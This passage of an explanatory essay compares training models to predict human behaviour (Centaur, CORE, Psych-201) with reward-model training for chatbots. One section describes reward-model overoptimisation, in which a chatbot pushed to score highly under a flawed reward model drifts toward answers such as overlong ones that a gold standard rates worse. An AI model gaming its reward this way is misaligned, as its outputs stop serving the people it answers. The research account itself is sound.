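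The Centaur team doesn't appear to have published a direct reply, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team had not answered its questions by publication. The closest thing to a reply is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large as Psych-101, and tests Centaur on the tasks that were not in its training data. Tuning improved its predictions on those tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). A model that had learned only the quirks of 160 experiments should not improve on new ones, although a habit such as repeating the last response could carry over to many of them.

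### Did more capacity cause more overfitting?

The trade-off did not appear for new participants. Oh and Gobet trained models for a single pass through the data, using adapters of rank 4 to 64, and higher ranks did better. A 0.6-billion-parameter model at rank 64 scored 0.513, about the same as a 14-billion-parameter model at rank 4 (0.516). Adding participants helped less each time, with successive doublings of the data improving the largest model's score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

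At rank 16, the scores of the eight models in the main comparison differed by only 0.028 on familiar experiments but by 0.244 on 18 new ones, where larger models did much better. Tuning improved the average score of all eight on the new experiments about half as much as on familiar ones, but it made some small models much worse at particular tasks. On a Stroop task, which typically asks people to name a word's ink colour and ignore its meaning, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score worsened from 0.28 to 0.63, while the 14-billion-parameter version's improved from 0.21 to 0.15.

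This resembles the pattern in vision, where larger AligNet students gained more than smaller ones. It also suggests that the number of different experiments is the limiting factor here, as the number of different photographs may be in THINGS. Oh and Gobet could not test this because they varied the number of participants but kept all 160 experiments. They also tested adapters of only one rank on new experiments, so it is unclear whether high-rank adapters transfer less well.

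A much smaller model provides a clearer case of capacity causing overfitting. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built CORE from a few established principles of memory and learning and trained it on seven million choices from Psych-201. They compared two ways of splitting its input text. Word fragments, which language models use, required 1.75 million parameters for their vectors, while speech sounds required about 11,000. The word-fragment version fitted the training choices better but predicted new sessions worse.

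CORE also predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the parameters. The comparison favours CORE, because it was trained on all these experiments and Centaur on only some. CORE contains no knowledge from outside the experiments, and it did worst on tasks about language and social judgement. Evidently, the knowledge in a large pretrained model matters more for new experiments than for familiar ones, for which a restricted model can be enough.

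### Reward models and the cost of optimising against them

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score by minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

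The reward model has the same role as AligNet's teacher. But AligNet's student learns from a fixed set of photographs, while a chatbot is trained on answers it writes itself. If the reward model overrates long answers, training will push the chatbot towards writing them. An error that affects few ordinary answers can therefore come to affect most of the chatbot's. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

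Measuring this trade-off with people would take a very large number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the result with the gold one. Because they didn't need people to label the comparisons, they could vary the number of labels and the size of the models separately.

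The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. When the language model wrote $n$ answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's ordinary ones, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the small model's errors reduce the gain. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at $d = 5$. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the $d$ inside the brackets.

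Larger reward models reached higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Greater capacity therefore helped here, unlike in direct training on THINGS, perhaps because the gold model's labels came from one consistent source, as AligNet's do. Penalizing movement away from the original language model did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from it, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

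These experiments used models from 2022 and a gold model whose labels were always consistent, so the threshold of 2,000 may not hold for human labels today.

### More labels, and labels written by AI

Later work suggests that the value of extra labels depends on what they measure. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. Larger models and more data steadily improved performance at detecting deceptively good answers, but there was no such trend on tests of subjective preference. People's tastes differ, so a model that gives each answer a single score can't satisfy everyone, however many labels it learns from.

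Collecting new labels during training also helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model on answers from the latest version of the language model. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, though the gains became smaller. New labels are most useful where the language model's answers have changed, because those are the answers on which the old reward model's errors matter.

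AI can write many of the labels if people check some of them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues used human-verified comparisons to guide language models that filtered and relabelled a much larger collection, then trained on 26 million of the resulting pairs. Based on their tests, they attribute the improvement to both this curation and the amount of data. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide which comparisons should go to people and which to AI. The mixed labels produced better reward models than labels from either source alone. Reserving human answers for the cases where synthetic ones are least reliable makes sense for images too.

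### Where the parallel breaks

A preference label marks the better of two answers but doesn't specify how a model should arrange its representations. Most reward models compute the score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the vector for an answer and $w$ is a trained list of weights. Any change to $h$ at right angles to $w$ leaves the score the same. If $h$ has 4,096 numbers, the label directly constrains only one of 4,096 independent directions.

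AligNet's labels constrain a model's representations much more than preferred answers do, because a student that matches all of the teacher's similarities must arrange its representations in the same way, apart from rotations and reflections. A language model could give the preferred answer every time and still represent lizards as similar to ferns.

Preference training may even make a model's behaviour less like people's. In their Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to be useful assistants. The instruction-tuned versions predicted human choices worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Studdiford and colleagues, however, found that instruction training improves the match with human similarity structure. The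 two studies measured different things. Studdiford and colleagues reconstructed each model's similarity structure from its own odd-one-out choices, while the Psych-201 study measured the probability each model gave to individual people's responses, including their mistakes, so a model could organise objects sensibly and still predict those mistakes poorly.

Centaur's training also constrains only its outputs, so any change in how it arranges concepts is a side effect. Du and colleagues found that a model's odd-one-out choices can agree with people much better than its vectors do, so Centaur's good score on THINGS doesn't show whether tuning brought its vectors closer to human judgements. A direct test would compare the distances between Centaur's vectors for the 1,854 THINGS objects, before and after tuning, with how similar people judge the objects to be. Testing objects left out of the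 tuning data would show whether any improvement generalises.
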